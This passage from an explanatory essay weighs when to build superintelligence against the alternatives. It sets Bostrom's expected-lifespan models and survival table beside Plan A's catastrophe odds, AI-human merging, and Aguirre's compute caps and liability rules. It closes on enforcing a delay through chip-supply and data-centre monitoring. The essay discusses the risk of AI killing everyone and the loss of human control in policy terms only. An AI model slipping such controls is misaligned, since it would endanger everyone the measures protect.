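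The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at between 5 and 20%. Kokotajlo cites a risk of about 15% that the plan would still end in catastrophe, and compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Building superintelligence soon

Bostrom rejects that comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Everyone alive today will die if nobody cures ageing, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure it. It could then enhance adults too, including people who would otherwise die long before any enhanced child qualified as a doctor.

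His simplest model compares building superintelligence with never building it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, he estimates that they would live about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it gives people more expected years of life if:

**(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40**

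This holds for any risk below about 97%. Few people would accept those odds, so Bostrom's fuller models give less weight to each extra century and let safety improve with time. Even so, he finds that a high risk is often worth taking for people alive now. In many cases he favours developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

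Advocates of enhancement want a long delay, so the more useful comparison is between building superintelligence now and building it in 20 years. About 16% of the people alive today will die in the next 20 years. Suppose that superintelligence would either save everybody or kill everybody:

| Risk of catastrophe if built now | Share of today's people who survive if built now | Risk in 20 years at which waiting would save as many |
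|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | None, because even a perfectly safe system could save only 84% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 76% |

If the present risk is 15%, a 20-year pause would lose more of these lives than it could save. If the risk is 80%, as many supporters of a halt would say, even a small improvement in safety is worth the wait. Much of the disagreement over timing is therefore about the size of the risk.

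Two other assumptions matter as much. The table counts only people alive today, because the 2026 paper deliberately considers only their interests. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The two results are consistent because they count different people, but anyone who also cares about future generations should give the 2026 result less weight.

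The table also assumes that nothing except superintelligence could save those who die while waiting. Plan A would allow AI as good as the best human scientists, and Alexander expects it to cure cancer by 2035. If he is right, most of the medical benefit could come before superintelligence, and far fewer people would die because of the wait.

If superintelligence came first, people could no longer use enhancement to prepare for it, though enhancement could still help them live longer or understand more. They would also have to trust the system that redesigned their brains.

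### Pursuing both at once

Those who want to merge people with AI hope to avoid choosing which route comes first. Implants would improve as machines did, so people would share in each advance. One reader of *AI 2040* considers this the most important way to keep people in control.

Merging people with AI would require implants and AI to advance at similar speeds, and at present they don't. Researchers have not yet shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better, while the best AI gets noticeably more capable within months. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what use it would be for a person to control ten computers by thought if an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster. An AI company could also leave the human out of the system. Merging therefore also requires a pause in AI development until the implants are good enough.

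### Keeping AI as a tool

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues against building superintelligence or its nearest predecessors. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. He wants to prevent systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task), and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. AI with only one or two of these properties can be a useful tool. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable, but it does only one thing and waits for instructions.

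Aguirre proposes four policies. Governments would measure the computing power companies use, and would cap the amount used to train and run any one system. A cap on running AI is unusual, and would limit how fast a system could work as well as how intelligent it could become. Developers of AI that combined all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, while makers of safer tools would have some protection from lawsuits. Finally, regulators would require more proof of safety for more dangerous systems.

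He offers little to those who want to enhance people. He lists human bioengineering among the things humanity has already decided not to do, and treats that decision as evidence that people can turn down a technology. He does leave room for superintelligence. People might one day choose to build "wise and powerful benefactors", but only once they understood how to do so safely, and the choice should belong to humanity as a whole.

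The proposal would preserve human control better than any plan that ends in superintelligence, and people would not have to trust an enhanced elite. However, their brains would remain slow, and their lifespans would stay the same unless AI tools helped doctors to cure ageing. The proposal's greatest difficulty is that permitted AI has become harder to separate from prohibited AI. In early 2025 Aguirre could write that AI lagged behind people in autonomy. By November 2026, commercially available models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. A government that adopted his plan now might have to restrict products that businesses already use. Companies could also connect many permitted tools into a system with all three properties.

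### Who could enforce a delay?

The United States and China are the only countries that could plausibly enforce a worldwide limit soon, because of their power over the supply of AI chips. Alexander notes that only a few companies, among them Nvidia and Huawei, can design these chips, and that the few factories able to make them are in the two countries or in places where they have great influence, such as Taiwan. The obstacle is mainly political, because a limit would be practical to monitor. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

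Appeals to the industry have achieved little. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. According to The Decoder, the letter started a wide debate but did not slow the industry. A company could delay its own work, but this would not stop its competitors or provide the decades that enhancement needs.

Enhancement also gets far less money than AI. Aguirre put investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Merge Labs, one of the better-funded brain-interface companies, has raised $252 million in total. Even $200 billion a year would be about 800 times that. Legal barriers to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo also hold back genetic enhancement. Kman thinks enhancing adults would take a huge project, and that a small one could not make much progress. He is starting an organisation that will spend its first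 year working out which methods are worth trying.

More money could bring a working method sooner, but the children would still take just as long to grow up. A government that wanted enhanced researchers at work by 2055 would need a safe way of creating them by 2030.
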